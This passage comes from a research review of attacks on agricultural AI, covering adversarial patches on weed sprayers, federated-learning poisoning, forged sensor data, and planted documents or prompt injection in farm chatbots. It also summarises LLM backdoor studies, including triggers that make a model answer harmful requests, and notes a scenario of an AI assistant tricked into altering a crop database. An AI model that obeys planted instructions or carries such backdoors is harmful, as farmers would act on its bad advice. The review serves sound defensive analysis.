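Size was probably the main problem. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced many false detections, so printing had not ruined the patterns. But when Hartnett and colleagues shrank a digital patch to 89.5 percent of its original size, its effect disappeared. They had designed some patches on satellite pictures in which the pattern covered ground 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. Varying the size during design didn't help, but they tried this on only one patch and warn that they tested few of the possible settings, so a better-prepared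 attacker might have done better.

A year earlier, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They designed their patches with varied sizes, angles and colours, using footage of the street and car park where they later tested them. They measured the detector's confidence that a car was present, then divided the average with the patch by the average without it.

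Roof patches in the street cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its usual level. In the car park, the figure was 21 percent for a blue car in the shade but 75 percent for a white car in the sun. Movement weakened the attack somewhat. Confidence fell to 25 percent of its usual level for a grey car parked in the sun and to 34 percent when the car was moving. Shade made no real difference to the patch on the grey car, but it made the patch on a white car more effective. The number of cars missed also depends on how much confidence the operator requires before counting a detection.

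Du and colleagues also tried laying strips around a car instead of putting a patch on its roof. In digital tests on the street scene, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 81 percent, compared with 71 percent for the roof patch. The printed strips did worse, reducing confidence by 57 percent for one car and 25 percent for another. This comparison is relevant to farms because an attacker could lay sheets on the soil between plants but could hardly put a sticker on every weed. Adding simulated weather to the design process made the patches less effective even in digital tests.

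Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also conclude that the best patch on a computer may not be the best outdoors. Their results don't count as a second physical test, because every printed-patch score and the numbers of video frames match those from Du and colleagues, whom the table's caption cites. Their new measurements are digital. An adversarial patch on the vehicle's roof cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 6 percent, but a patch of random colours cut it to 20 percent, so simply covering the roof accounted for most of the drop.

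That control result matters for judging the threat. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch is worth worrying about only if no easier attack would do the same job. Their example is a stop sign, which a vandal could cover with a plastic sheet or knock down. On a farm, a tarpaulin would likewise hide weeds from any camera.

A later paper, *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection*, also notes that a patch often fails when the viewpoint changes slightly or something covers part of it. For this reason, many researchers now design patterns that cover a whole vehicle. An attacker could not cover a field of crops in the same way, and growing leaves would soon hide part of any sheet laid on the ground.

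Distance would be less of an obstacle for an attack on a sprayer. The cameras on the Australian system tested in *Precision robotic spot-spraying* (Rahimi Azghadi, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) point straight down from at least a metre above the soil. That is closer to the phone photographs in which the desert attack worked than to the drone footage in which it failed. But the sprayer is moving, so each patch is in view only briefly.

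Searches of two research databases found no report of a physical attack on a working sprayer, weeder, harvester, farm drone or autonomous tractor. Someone may have published one elsewhere, and manufacturers may have run private tests. For now, anyone estimating the risk to farm machinery has to extrapolate from research on attacks against cars.

### The mistakes that weeding machines already make

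An attack on a weeding machine would matter only if it caused noticeably more errors than the machine already makes. The machine's normal error rate varies a great deal with the crop, the weeds and the settings.

*Field Test and Evaluation of A Smart Sprayer for Precision Weeding* reports a trial in a lettuce field, where the sprayer used nozzles spaced a centimetre apart to treat individual plants. It hit 84.5 percent of the weeds, but also 17.6 percent of the lettuces. The researchers describe the crop figure as moderate, but it could be a serious loss for a grower using a herbicide that kills lettuce.

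The sugarcane trials by Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues had better results. Over 25 hectares, spot spraying controlled weeds 97 percent as well as spraying the whole field, with 35 percent less herbicide. The team collected more than 1.4 million pictures for its six trials and trained models specifically for the sites where they would be used. Besides improving accuracy, training for specific sites might make an attack harder, because a patch designed for one site's model might not work on another's.

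Machines can do much worse when conditions differ from those in training. *Targeted weed management of Palmer amaranth using robotics and deep learning (YOLOv7)* describes a small robot that sprayed 24 of 37 weeds in its best outdoor trial and also sprayed 13 empty spots, though it never sprayed the corn. The plants grew in tubs, and the main difficulty was that outdoor light was much brighter than in the training pictures. Growing Produce's *Laser Weed Control in the Farm Field* reports that tomato plants that lean and blow in the wind confuse the sensors of automated weeders, which then miss weeds or damage the crop.

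Laser weeders have some of the lowest error rates, at least on the small broadleaf weeds that suit them. Rutgers (2026) summarises trials in which a laser machine reduced the mass of weeds by more than 97 percent compared with untreated plots, while injuring about 1 percent of the crop in peas and 2 to 3 percent in spinach and beets. A laser has to hit the weed's growing point, whereas a spray nozzle covers a small area. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* notes that this wider coverage lets sprayers tolerate moderate errors in locating a weed. An attack that shifted a weed's apparent position by a few centimetres might therefore make a laser miss without affecting a sprayer.

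The farmer's choice of settings can matter more than any of this. *Commercial Sprayer Efficiency for Application Success on Targeted Weeds* (2025) reports the share of weeds that Deere's See & Spray treated at different sensitivity settings. For the plant family that includes Palmer amaranth and waterhemp, two of the worst weeds in American fields, the share ranged from 48.3 to 98.0 percent. It ranged from 55.8 to 98.5 percent for yellow nutsedge and from 84.4 to 99.6 percent for the bindweed family. An ordinary setting can thus make the sprayer miss about half of an important group of weeds without any attack on the model.

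The lettuce trial allows a rough estimate of the effort an attack would take. Without interference, the sprayer missed 15.5 percent of weeds. To double that, an attacker would have to protect about 18 percent of the weeds the sprayer would otherwise hit. Suppose each printed sheet makes a camera miss every weed in one picture, and the picture covers a square 1.6 metres wide, the width of a sugarcane row in the Australian trials. If the weeds were spread evenly, the attacker would need about 700 sheets per hectare, which the driver would see.

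A sticker on the camera lens would avoid this problem because it would travel with the machine. Wu and colleagues mention this but didn't test it. Anyone who can reach the lens can also smear it with mud, which needs no knowledge of the model and looks like an accident.

### Satellite maps and false claims

Patch attacks are better suited to subsidy or insurance fraud than to sabotage, because a fraudster needs to change the record of only one field and controls what is on it. The European Union requires its member states to use satellite images to check farmers' subsidy claims, and insurers in many countries use such images to help assess crop losses.

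In the earliest study of such attacks on satellite images, *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) placed simulated patches in the middle of satellite scenes and tried to make a model assign a label of their choice ("crop field", "hospital", "office building" or "park"). Each patch was a grid of half-metre coloured squares, 30 to 50 metres on each side, which shows how large a patch might have to be.

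The satellite photographs the same place repeatedly, so one patch has to work across many dates. A patch designed from a single picture produced the attacker's chosen label in 11.9 to 19.2 percent of cases, depending on its size. Designing the patch from the first four pictures raised that to between 31.3 and 53.1 percent. The total error rate was higher, at up to 67.3 percent, because some patches caused a different wrong label. The attacks were white-box, and the test used only 66 scenes with high sun and little cloud.

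To build the largest patch, a landowner would have to lay 10,000 coloured tiles over a quarter of a hectare. A neighbour or inspector would notice, and the tiles would take up land that could have grown the crop. The model in this experiment also had an easier task than a subsidy office does, because it gave a single label to a whole scene, whereas a crop map has to separate wheat from barley, often by following how each field's colour changes through the season. Czaja and colleagues show how much one crop field changes between satellite passes, so a fixed pattern of tiles would have to match a crop that sprouts, ripens and disappears.

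Instead of using tiles, a landowner could alter the image files, as in the digital attacks on hyperspectral images. This would require breaking into the systems of the satellite operator or of the agency or insurer that receives the files. At that point it may be simpler to change the map itself.

Photographs submitted by claimants are a more obvious weakness. Some subsidy agencies and insurers accept pictures from a farmer's phone, so the person who would gain from a false claim also controls the image. If a model assesses the damage, the small changes that fooled leaf models might also work on it, though the claimant would need a copy of the model or a good substitute. Sending a photograph of someone else's ruined field is easier, and agencies try to prevent that by checking the location and time recorded with each picture. None of the experiments on altered images involved a real subsidy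 or insurance claim, so they can't show how often either kind of fraud would succeed.

### Weeds that pass for crops

A weed can also escape detection by a camera without a human attacker. According to Messenger News' *John Deere* (2025), See & Spray has been trained to recognise healthy corn, soybeans and cotton at each stage of growth, and in a corn field it classifies each plant as corn or not corn. A weed that looked enough like corn would therefore survive. Some weeds already resemble a crop by chance. Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues note that nutgrass, the main target of their sugarcane trials, is similar in colour and shape to young cane.

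Over many generations, weeding can make weeds look more like the crop. The classic example is barnyard grass in rice paddies. Farmers pulled out the plants that were easy to recognise, so the ones that looked most like rice left more seed, and some populations now closely resemble young rice. Botanists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov. A camera-guided weeder could have the same effect if it kept sparing weeds with some inherited trait. That trait would be whatever the model relied on, so the surviving weeds might look nothing like the crop to a person.

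Field trials have found that camera sprayers miss some kinds of plants more than others. *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025) describes a three-year trial in Arkansas soybeans in which the sprayer cut herbicide use on standing weeds by 43 to 59 percent. At the low sensitivity setting, however, it sprayed only the larger weeds. The small pigweeds it missed had grown too big to control by the next spraying, and they produced seed. The number of weed seeds in the soil rose by 280 percent a year. Soybean yields in those plots were slightly higher, according to the Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station, so a farmer who looked only at the harvest would not have noticed the weed problem.

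If staying small until the sprayer has passed is partly inherited, this setting would favour weeds that emerge late or grow slowly at first. The Arkansas team counted plants and seeds but did not test for inherited change, so its results don't show that weeds are adapting to the camera. Developers also have an advantage over the rice farmers of the past, because they can retrain a model each winter on pictures of the weeds it missed, while an annual weed produces only one or a few generations a year. Getting those pictures requires someone to walk the field after spraying and photograph the weeds that are left.

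## Poisoned training data, sensor readings and farm advice

Retraining a weed detector on the weeds it missed improves it only if the new pictures are labeled correctly. Whoever supplies the pictures can therefore change what the model learns without touching its code or placing anything in front of a camera. False sensor readings can similarly affect irrigation and greenhouse systems, and false documents can affect farm chatbots, but this counts as poisoning only if the model learns from the false data.

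### Wrong labels and hidden triggers

An attacker could poison the diagnosis app described earlier, which learns from its users' photographs, by reporting potato leaves with early blight as healthy. Each false label makes the next version slightly more likely to call such leaves healthy. If the shift is large enough, a grower whose crop has early blight sees "healthy" on the screen and doesn't spray.

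A simple calculation gives a sense of how many false labels this takes. With the usual loss function, a model does best when the probability it gives for a group of similar photographs matches the share of labels in that group. If the group has n correctly labelled photographs of blight and the attacker adds m that look the same but say "healthy", then

P(healthy) = m / (n + m)

With 100 correct photographs, 50 false ones raise the probability of the wrong answer to 33 percent, so the model still answers "blight". Changing the answer takes more than 100 false photographs. An attacker would find that hard for a common disease and much easier for a rare one, such as a disease in one of the smallest categories of Echim and colleagues' collection.

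A backdoor attack needs fewer false records. The attacker adds a distinctive mark to photographs of diseased leaves and labels them healthy. Other photographs almost never contain the mark, so even 20 from the attacker could be the model's only training examples of it. These counts are only illustrations, because real networks also learn from photographs outside the group.

About ten literature searches found no experiment that poisoned the training data of a crop disease, weed or yield model, so there is no published basis for estimating what share of false labels would ruin one or how far its accuracy would fall. The closest evidence is an experiment on satellite images described in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022). Researchers planted a backdoor in a land-use classifier by adding triggers and false labels to some of its training images. A crop map could have the same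 weakness if its makers accepted training labels from outsiders.

A diagnosis app is vulnerable to poisoned data only if its developers retrain it on strangers' labels without checking them. An agronomist who looked at a sample of the new photographs would probably notice blighted leaves labeled healthy.

### One bad farm in a shared model

Checking the photographs is harder in federated learning, because they never leave the farm. According to *FedXCrop* (2026), which applies the method to crop disease, developers use it anyway because farm data can be sensitive, spread across many sites and expensive to send over a poor connection. The paper also lists earlier federated projects on rice, wheat and soybeans.

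Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, set out the usual procedure. A central server sends the current model to every participant, say ten farms. Each farm trains its copy on its own photographs and returns the new internal settings. The server averages them into a new shared model and sends that out, and the cycle repeats until the model meets some stopping condition. The average gives more weight to farms with more data:

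θₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) · θᵢ,ₜ

Here θᵢ,ₜ is farm i's settings after round t, |Dᵢ| is the number of photographs that farm holds, and |D| is the total across all farms. An attacker who controls one farm can train on false labels, or skip the training and send back invented settings.

Consider a single setting, and suppose all ten farms hold the same number of photographs. Nine honest farms want to raise the setting by 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 9.0. The tenth farm sends −8. The server's average is

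(9.0 − 8) / 10 = 0.1

so one farm has cancelled nearly all of what the others learned. Now suppose 10,000 phones train the model, and 9,999 honest ones want to raise the setting by an average of 1.0. The same false update gives

(9,999 − 8) / 10,000 = 0.9991

which is almost no change. To drag this average down to 0.1, the attacker would have to send −8,999, which a simple cap on the size of updates would stop, or control about 1,000 of the phones.

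Weighting farms by how much data they have can make a small group even more vulnerable. The server can't see the photographs, so it relies on each farm's own count. If nine farms report 1,000 photographs each and the attacker claims 9,000, the attacker's weight rises from 10 to 50 percent and the average falls to −3.5.

The server can limit the damage by combining the updates differently. The median is the middle value, or halfway between the two middle values when the number of farms is even. A trimmed mean sorts the K updates, discards the β lowest and β highest, and averages the rest:

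trimmed mean = (w₍β₊₁₎ + … + w₍K₋β₎) / (K − 2β)

The table applies these rules to three invented cases, with β = 1. In the last case there is no attacker, but three of the ten farms have a disease that has never appeared on the other seven. Those three want to raise the setting by 3, and the others don't want to change it.

| Ten farms | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest and similar | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
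| Nine honest, one attacker | 0.1 | 0.975 | 1.0 |
| All honest, three with a local disease | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0 |

The median stops the attacker completely, but it also discards everything the three farms learned about their disease. Trimming three values from each end would do the same. This puts farms with unusual crops or diseases at a disadvantage, though their photographs may be the most useful to the shared model. Large differences between honest farms' updates also make an attack harder to detect. An update of −8 stands out when the others lie between 0.8 and 1.2, but not when they range from −10 to 10.

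*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) similarly criticizes these rules, saying researchers usually design them for particular attacks or simplified conditions that don't fully allow for differences among honest participants. It also mentions recent studies suggesting that the attacks are less severe than earlier work implied.

The searches found attack experiments on federated learning, but none used farm data. Atmoko, Setiawan and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Federated Learning for IoT Devices*, simulated 100 to 5,000 devices learning to recognise digits, clothing and everyday objects, with 10 to 30 percent of the devices malicious. Average accuracy under attack was 65.0 percent when the devices' updates were combined by plain averaging, 73.8 percent with the median, 78.9 percent with a trimmed mean and 82.7 percent with Krum, a rule that keeps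 only the update closest to its neighbours. In a group of ten farms, Krum would adopt one typical farm's update and ignore the other nine.

The reported attack success rates are less trustworthy. The overall rate against plain averaging is 87.9 percent, which is higher than the rate for any of the four kinds of attack tested. For each of the other rules, the rate is exactly the same across all four kinds, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

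*Federated Art Chase* (2026) studies a system closer in scale to a small group of farms. Three participants, with 34.3 percent of the weight in the average, changed the label "circle" to "donut" on 888 training images, nearly two-thirds of all the circles. The finished model misclassified only 12.6 percent of test circles as donuts, and its overall accuracy was still 96.5 percent. A backdoor attack by the same participants succeeded more often with less poisoned data. They planted a trigger in 6.8 percent of all the training images, and the attack worked 21.9 percent of the time. Both rates fell below 2 percent when the server used FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. A farm cooperative could create such a dataset by paying an agronomist to label a few hundred photographs, but they would have to include the local diseases, or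 FLTrust might penalise updates from farms that have them.

Other results make small groups of attackers look more dangerous. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) cites an experiment on clothing pictures in which label flipping by 4 percent of participants cut recognition of the targeted category by 10 percent. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that the attacker doesn't need to know the model's design. Liang and colleagues describe a test in which 15 percent of participants, equivalent to about two farms in a group of ten, ruined a digit-recognition model with updates designed to get past statistical defences.

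Crude attacks are easier to catch. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), one attacker among 11 honest participants sent random noise or reversed its updates. The server gave each participant a reputation score. The attacker's score stayed near 0.05, while honest participants scored at least 0.85. The study didn't test farms, where honest updates may differ more and make fair scores harder to calculate.

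These results apply to agriculture only if an attacker can get into the group. Ten neighbours who know each other are unlikely to admit a stranger, but an attacker who broke into one member's computer would have the same influence as that member.

### False sensor readings

A false reading can cause harm immediately or later. If a moisture sensor reports dry soil when the soil is wet, an irrigation controller may open a valve and waterlog the crop. If the system also stores that reading and retrains on it, the model may keep giving bad advice after the attack ends.

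In *Seeds of Deception*, Bhat and Kumar showed that falsified moisture and humidity readings made a small plant-monitoring prototype at Texas A&M University irrigate although the soil had not changed. The device didn't check where its readings came from. Its neural network classified leaf photographs and apparently had no part in the watering, so this was data tampering rather than an attack on a learned model. They also listed poisoned training data as a threat to the leaf network but did not test such an attack.

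False readings can also mislead a trained model. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (2019) describes attacks on models that predict when machinery needs maintenance. The false values stayed within each sensor's normal range, so a check for impossible readings would have missed them, and the wrong predictions delayed repairs. An irrigation model could fail in the same way if it relied heavily on the falsified sensor and no other source, such as a second probe or a grower walking the field, contradicted the readings.

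*Piping Botnet* (2018), a study of smart irrigation, judged it impractical to fake readings from many sensors at once. Most sensors were connected to the controller by cable, so an attacker would have to reach each one or compromise the supplier. The study expected wireless sensors to let attackers do this remotely.

Alsalem (2026), in *Securing AI-Driven Systems for Environmental Sustainability in IoT Applications*, tested how forged wireless readings affect a model trained on them. The data were ten years of daily minimum temperatures from Melbourne and five years of fine-particle pollution readings from Beijing. Neither dataset is about farming, but forecasts of cold nights matter to growers. The model predicted each value from the seven before it, so one forged reading enters eight training examples, seven times as an input and once as the value to predict.

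Alsalem added forged readings equal to 5 to 50 percent of the number of genuine ones. At 50 percent, which makes one reading in three false, the error in pollution forecasts rose by about 5 percent when the forgeries imitated ordinary readings. It rose by about 46 percent when Alsalem designed them to get past a filter that discards unusual values, even though the model in that test had no such filter.

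The forgeries did more damage with the filter in place, raising the error by about 26 percent when they looked ordinary and 104 percent when they did not. The filter removes values that lie far from the median, including genuine extremes. Suppose the lowest temperatures on seven nights are 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1 degrees. The median is 9 and the typical distance from it is 1 degree, so the filter would discard the genuine reading of 1 degree but keep a forged reading of 9. A model trained on the remaining data has fewer examples of severe cold, the event fruit growers most need to be warned about.

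An attacker could use this to suppress warnings. The pollution model missed 33 percent of the worst episodes without any attack. Forged readings raised that to 38 to 87 percent without the filter, and to 51 to 100 percent with it. The temperature model missed about 65 percent of cold nights even without an attack, so it would have been a poor frost alarm. "Cold" meant the coldest 15 percent of nights in the training data, which may not be cold enough to damage a crop.

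Alsalem proposes checking who sent a reading rather than how plausible it looks. Each sensor adds a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the server rejects any message whose code doesn't match. In a software test, the server rejected all 20,000 forged messages and accepted all 5,000 genuine ones. Some radio networks already include such a check, and Alsalem's design is for simpler links that don't. The check can't stop an attacker who steals a key, tampers with the sensor itself or jams the signal.

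Jamming and similar attacks leave a gap in the data that a grower may notice. In *Cyber Attacks on Smart Farming Infrastructure*, Sontowski, Gupta and colleagues disconnected an indoor plant monitor from its Wi-Fi network, which stopped its readings from reaching the cloud but didn't falsify any. *A review of remote sensing-based crop yield estimation* warns that false readings from a single compromised sensor could skew models' harvest predictions, but it includes no experiment that measures the effect.

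### A study of "data poisoning" that measures something else

The abstract of Mickalson's *Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks on Smart Farm Devices Using Machine Learning*, a George Washington University thesis, describes 23 data files and lists four types of attack: password, backdoor, injection and man-in-the-middle. All four are general attacks on computers and networks, so the thesis may not fill the gap in the farm evidence, despite its title. In network security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a computer, not a hidden behaviour in a model, and an injection usually means inserting a malicious command into a database or web form.

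A man-in-the-middle attacker secretly relays and alters messages between two devices, and could deliver false readings that a model is later trained on. The thesis reports a detector that recognises signs of these attacks with 99 percent accuracy, which could help keep intruders out. But the abstract mentions no crop model trained on corrupted records, and the detector's accuracy does not measure how much false training data a farm model could tolerate.

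Intrusion detectors' high scores on network data can also be misleading. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) reports an artefact in how the files of Edge-IIoTset, a dataset for training these detectors, store records, so a detector may learn where a record came from instead of how an attack behaves. The study also identifies man-in-the-middle attacks as the most serious for falsified moisture readings, but the dataset has only 1,229 records of them.

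Attackers can also poison intrusion detectors. *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks* changed the labels on normal records in two network datasets, at rates from 5 to 30 percent, and found serious damage at 30 percent. Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning on four types of detector with three datasets from internet-connected devices. The models in both studies are used to protect networks and make no decisions about crops.

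### Planted documents and farm chatbots

Many farm chatbots look things up before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *AgriRegion* (2025) explains the method and describes one such system. The software searches a library of documents, such as pest advisories, for passages related to the farmer's question. It then gives the question and those passages to a language model, which uses the passages to write an answer.

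An attacker can exploit this step without access to the model. Suppose a chatbot's library includes pages from the open web, and someone publishes a page that recommends the wrong fungicide for tomato blight. When a farmer asks how to treat tomato blight, the search returns the page because it closely matches the question, and the model repeats the recommendation. The page can contain a false statement or an indirect prompt injection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that defences which inspect only the user's message miss such attacks, and that one planted document can affect everyone whose question retrieves it.

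The chance of a bad answer is the product of two others:

P(bad answer) = P(search returns the page) × P(model follows it, once returned)

When a chatbot searches a library of pages for an answer, an attacker's success in planting false pages does not depend directly on the library's size, because the search ranks pages by how well they match the question. The blog post *i can make your llm believe what i want* describes an experiment in which five planted texts among 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the attacker's chosen answer 97 percent of the time. A question about a minor crop in a local language might be even easier to target, because few genuine pages would match it.

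Three searches found no published test of a farm chatbot against planted documents or injected instructions. The closest parallel is *AIP* (2025), which tested an attack on retrieval from a medical library that targeted particular medicines. Pesticide advice is like medical advice because the product and the dose both matter. The result would apply to a farm chatbot only if the chatbot took in documents that outsiders can write or edit, and its model followed the planted page even when official guidance contradicted it. A chatbot that uses only a government's own leaflets would be much harder to attack this way.

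The 2026 studies of farm advice systems examine unsafe answers that arise without an attacker. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) warns that wrong doses or recommendations of banned pesticides can harm a farmer's health or income, and tests answers against individual facts that experts selected. Its system retrieves verified facts separately from the model that phrases the reply. This should make it harder for an attacker to insert a false web page, provided nobody tampers with the verified facts.

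*Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) proposes an evaluation that tests, among other things, whether a model refuses high-risk requests. It recommends that a model lacking evidence should say it is unsure or refer the farmer to a local expert. A planted page would defeat that rule because it looks like evidence, so the proposal to filter sources before the model answers is more useful protection. The paper also recommends recording each document's source, date and region. Region matters because a page can be accurate in one place and still recommend a product that is banned where the farmer lives. Kpodo (2026), in *Beyond the model*, adds that evaluations should examine whether farmers trust the advice and can use it, which also affects how much harm a bad answer does.

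An attacker can also try to plant text in the language model's original training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this takes. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

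With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to poison. One likely reason the number stays constant is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model has learned about the phrase.

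Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave finished models further training. They taught Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. Developers often use this type of training to adapt a general model to farming, so a contractor who writes some of the example answers could plant a trigger. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this would be than on how practical it is to poison public web pages.

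The experiment did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a smaller test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complicated behaviour, such as recommending a plausible but wrong dose for one pesticide on one crop, would need more documents than producing gibberish.

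The attacker would also have to find a trigger that farmers already type, such as the name of a pesticide, because a farmer is unlikely to enter a strange phrase by accident. But the training text may contain thousands of genuine pages that give the correct dose for that pesticide, and the planted documents would have to compete with them.

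## Threat models and expert warnings

Published experiments cover only a few of the attacks that somemight try on a farm. Security analysts assess the rest from the system's design by building a threat model, a structured list of who might attack the system, by what route and with what effect. They diagram the system's parts, list what an attacker could do at each one, and score the results. Expert warnings about farm AI since 2018 mostly rest on the same sort of reasoning.

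### How analysts build a threat model

Software developers have used threat models for more than 25 years. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. The analyst starts with a diagram of the system's parts, the data that flows between them, and the boundaries where data arrives from a less trusted source.

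Many analysts then check the diagram against STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after six kinds of threat. Spoofing means pretending to be another person or device. Tampering means changing data or code. Repudiation means denying an action, which is easy if the system keeps no log. Information disclosure means leaking confidential data, denial of service stops a system from working, and elevation of privilege gives people permissions they shouldn't have.

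The number of threats depends heavily on the diagram. Al Asif, Hasan and colleagues (2022), in *STRIDE-based Cyber Security Threat Modeling for IoT-enabled Precision Agriculture Systems*, found 58 threats to a typical farm network. They examined ten data flows and five parts: remote users, local phone users, two gateways that relay data, and the equipment that irrigates or sprays. They applied all six kinds of threat to the parts, but only tampering, disclosure and denial of service to the data flows. That gives

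5 × 6 + 10 × 3 = 60

possible threats, and the team listed all but two of them.

Al Asif and colleagues left out the sensors, the small computers that the sensors plug into, the cloud service and the satellite images because they assumed these were trustworthy or protected by someone else. Including those four parts and their six data flows under the same rules would have raised the count from 58 threats to as many as 100, although the farm would have been no more dangerous. The 58 also exclude false readings that start at the sensor, which Bhat and Kumar later used to make their plant monitor irrigate.

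*TMAP* (2023), which applies STRIDE to industrial equipment, describes the large number of threats as the method's drawback and uses ratings to decide which ones matter most. A common rating method, DREAD, adds up five marks out of ten:

score = damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability

The total ranges from 5 to 50. None of the five scores measures how often anyone has tried the attack or whether anyone would want to, so an easy, harmful attack can score very high even if no one has a reason to carry it out.

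*Threat analysis in Dairy Farming 4.0* estimates how likely each threat is. Too few attacks on farm machine learning models have been recorded to calculate likelihoods from past cases, so estimates in this field are mostly the analyst's judgement. If its diagram matches the real system, a threat model is better evidence that an attack route exists than of how likely an attack is, and engineers can use it to decide what to test first.

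### Warnings from 2018 to 2025

A joint team of US government and industry analysts gave an early official warning in the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program's *Threats to Precision Agriculture* (2018), with support from the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The team visited or interviewed several large farms and equipment makers, then wrote eight hypothetical scenarios, some based partly on real cases. Homeland Security released the document in October 2018, according to US-CERT's *Cybersecurity Threats to Precision Agriculture* (2018), though it carries a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily those of the government.

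Several scenarios involve false data. In one, an activist steals herd records from large cattle operations, alters them to suggest foot-and-mouth disease, and posts them online. Proving there was no outbreak could take weeks, and in the meantime other countries might stop buying American meat. The experts the team interviewed considered a faked outbreak one of the most damaging possibilities, although it involves no error by a machine-learning model. Other scenarios are closer to the sensor attacks described earlier. In one, a neighbour hacks a soil-moisture sensor so that the irrigation system floods a field. In another, someone falsifies the readings that control an automated dairy barn.

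The planting-season scenarios involve machinery failures. In one, a farmer receives a faulty software update just before planting and must either wait for a fix or plant mechanically, with about half as many corn seeds per acre. In a larger version, hundreds of farmers install pirated diagnostic software with a hidden flaw, which attackers use to disable their tractors when planting starts. A foreign government might also shut down imported machinery at planting or harvest.

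The team said little about machine learning. It noted that someone could manipulate training data to make a model predict badly, and it expected poorly tested models to become a larger problem over time. It also concluded that the security measures used in other industries were "largely sufficient" for precision agriculture. Its main worry about farm equipment was timing, because losing a tractor for two weeks costs far more in planting season than in winter.

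In February 2022, Asaf Tzachor of the University of Cambridge and four colleagues published a broader risk analysis in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. AIhub's *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022), which reprints the university's summary, reports their concern that attackers could poison datasets or shut down sprayers, drones and robotic harvesters. The journal article concentrates on ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and interference with self-driving machines. It is a reasoned argument and includes no experiments.

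Tzachor and colleagues were especially concerned that if many commercial farms came to depend on a few machine-learning platforms, one successful attack could affect a great deal of land. Accidents could be widespread too. If farms across a region used the same algorithms to fertilise the same crop, a faulty model could overapply fertiliser on all of them.

The argument is stronger than its examples of shared platforms, TensorFlow and PyTorch. These are software libraries for building models, and two models built with the same library can have completely different weaknesses, although malicious code in the library could affect both. The argument fits Deere's sprayers better because they share a finished model.

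Tzachor and colleagues propose remedies that would help with some attacks more than others. To counter deliberate attacks, friendly hackers could look for weaknesses while a product is still in development. "Digital sandboxes", supervised test farms where new systems run before their general release, would catch accidental faults well, but a backdoor could still go undetected. The researchers also recommend data cooperatives, through which farmers own and share their records. These could give farmers more control, but the shared data would need protection against members who contribute false records.

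Unlike the earlier warnings, Bhat and Kumar's 2025 study includes tests of some of the threats it lists. They applied STRIDE to their small plant monitor, used false readings to make it irrigate, intercepted its unencrypted data, and delayed its alerts by flooding the app with requests. They also found that a compromised phone could give an attacker control of the device. They list altered leaf photographs as a threat but report no test of them. Even without an attack, the monitor's disease model was only 76 percent accurate on live hibiscus plants, compared with 96 percent on standard test pictures.

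Two other scenarios in the study are much more speculative. In one, an attacker tricks an AI assistant into changing records in a database of genetically modified crops, which leads to seeds with harmful traits. In the other, an attacker overloads data centres so that their cooling systems drain local drinking water and cause a drought. Bhat and Kumar call both scenarios conceptual when introducing them, yet in their results section they describe the database attacks as "shown" to be feasible. Changing a database record doesn't change any seeds, so somebody would still have to build the altered gene, put it into a plant and multiply the seed without breeders noticing anything in trials.

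### A greenhouse threat model with 123 entries

*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, April 2026) applied the same methods to greenhouses and indoor farms. Vakhnovskyi heads IOGRU, a New York company whose climate-control platform runs at more than 30 commercial sites in the United States, and he used that platform as his model. He divided it into 25 parts: ten types of sensor, five types of equipment, an on-site controller, four communication channels, three cloud components and two connections to outside services.

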